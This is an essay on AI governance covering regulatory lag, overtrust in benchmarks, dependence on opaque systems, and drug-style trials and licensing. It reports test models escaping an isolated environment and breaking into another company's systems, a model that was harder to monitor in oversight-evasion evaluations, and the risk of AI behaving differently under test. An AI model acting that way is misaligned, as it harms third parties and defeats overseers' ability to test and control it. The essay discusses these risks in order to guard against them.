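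Suppose a parliament starts work on a law when machines can do tasks that take a person one day. If the length of these tasks doubles every six months and the law takes two years, machines will be able to do 16-day tasks by the time the law comes into force. Internet platforms changed more slowly, yet the European Union's Digital Services Act arrived long after billions of people had started using them.

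Noticing late does little damage if people can still change course. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in made people more worried about AI while they still had time to act on what they had learned. It would be unwise to assume that every warning will be as survivable.

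### Trusting a machine that is not superior

People can also do harm by believing an AI system is superior when it isn't. Suppose a city buys a system because it scored 99.9% on a famous test. Officials let it decide which bridges to inspect first, a task the test did not measure. An engineer sees a crack in a bridge near the bottom of the list and objects, but her managers assume the system's ranking is more reliable than her judgement. They postpone the inspection and the bridge collapses. Their mistake is to trust the system as a chess player would trust a strong engine, even though the system has no record of judging bridges.

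Companies may have a reason to encourage this mistake. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive to declare AGI. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the company changed several of the model's published scores after the launch. A buyer who relied on the first version would have had the wrong numbers, though the corrections do not prove dishonesty. Not everyone in the industry exaggerates. On the day of Huang's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

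### Decisions that nobody can examine

A third kind of harm can occur even if no one misjudges the machine. Society may gradually accept important decisions whose real logic is hidden from the people who are supposed to govern them. Jun-Yong Park (2026) calls this the "first-contact problem" in *Automation Without Understanding*, though the term does not refer to a dramatic meeting with a superintelligence.

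A government department might start asking a model for advice on financial risk. The advice is usually right, so the department comes to depend on it. Experts who used to do the work retire, and nobody replaces them because the model seems to make them unnecessary. Then conditions change, and the model starts to give bad advice or pursues a target that nobody would have chosen. The department can't trace the fault, and it no longer has the staff to manage without the model. Park writes that it is dangerous to depend on a system we can't understand.

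Park compares mathematicians to the engineers who understand water chemistry in an automated treatment plant, whose knowledge matters most when the automation fails. He also gives the example of a small neural network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, by turning addition into rotation around a circle. Researchers could work this out only because they already knew the mathematics it was using. If universities stop training mathematicians, society will lose some of its ability to inspect machines just as it needs that ability more.

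Park reports that Harvard has cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. This is evidence that the supply of experts is shrinking, but he blames budget cuts and university restructuring as well as the belief that machines can do the work. Dependence on AI may therefore be only a small part of the cause so far.

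Park wants AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state their most important claims in a form that a computer can check. As with proofs in Lean, this would help only where people can state the question exactly. Park accepts that a valid proof can still rest on false premises.

### Governing what we do not understand

The best reply is that societies already govern many things they do not understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody discovered how it relieves pain until 1971. Regulators can find out whether a medicine works without knowing how it works.

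Suppose 2,000 patients take part in a trial, and half are randomly given a new drug. If 100 patients die in the group without the drug and 60 die in the group with it, the drug very probably saves lives, because chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand trials. A government could test an AI system that recommends treatments in the same way, even if no doctor could follow its reasoning. The trial would also show if people had wrongly thought the system superior.

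Licences can then limit a product to the uses that people have tested. A system with a licence to read X-rays would need a separate one to set doses of medicine, and the city in the earlier example could not have used a score from a set of games to justify handing over its bridges. Liability helps with faults that the trials miss. If a company has to pay for the harm its product does, it has a strong reason to look for faults itself, and a court can often establish that the product caused the harm without understanding how it works.

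These methods require institutions with enough independence and skill to run the trials, but they don't require the public to understand a superior intellect or even agree on whether it has met one. Park proposes public bodies with their own access to the most advanced models, so that those who judge the systems do not depend entirely on the companies that build them.

Medicine has learned from mistakes that society could survive. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Manufacturers could still withdraw the drug, and governments could tighten their rules. If an AI system caused harm that was both vast and irreversible, nobody could use the lesson, and no company could pay for the damage.

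Trials are also bad at ruling out rare disasters. If a system makes 3,000 decisions in a trial without a serious failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand decisions. If it then makes a million decisions a year, it could still have almost a thousand serious failures. That failure rate might be acceptable for a system that recommends treatments one patient at a time, but not for one where a single failure could start a war.

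A trial is also reliable only if the product behaves in use as it did under test. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in use, but software can behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

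An AI system might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. The company called this decline serious, though it said the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This suggests that people could find it harder to tell if a later model behaved differently under test, but it does not show that Astra does so.

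Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and regulators could monitor AI systems in everyday use in the same way. The road tests worked because the cars polluted every day. Monitoring, like random checks on an adviser's answers, could easily miss a machine that misbehaved only once, when it had the opportunity to do irreversible harm.
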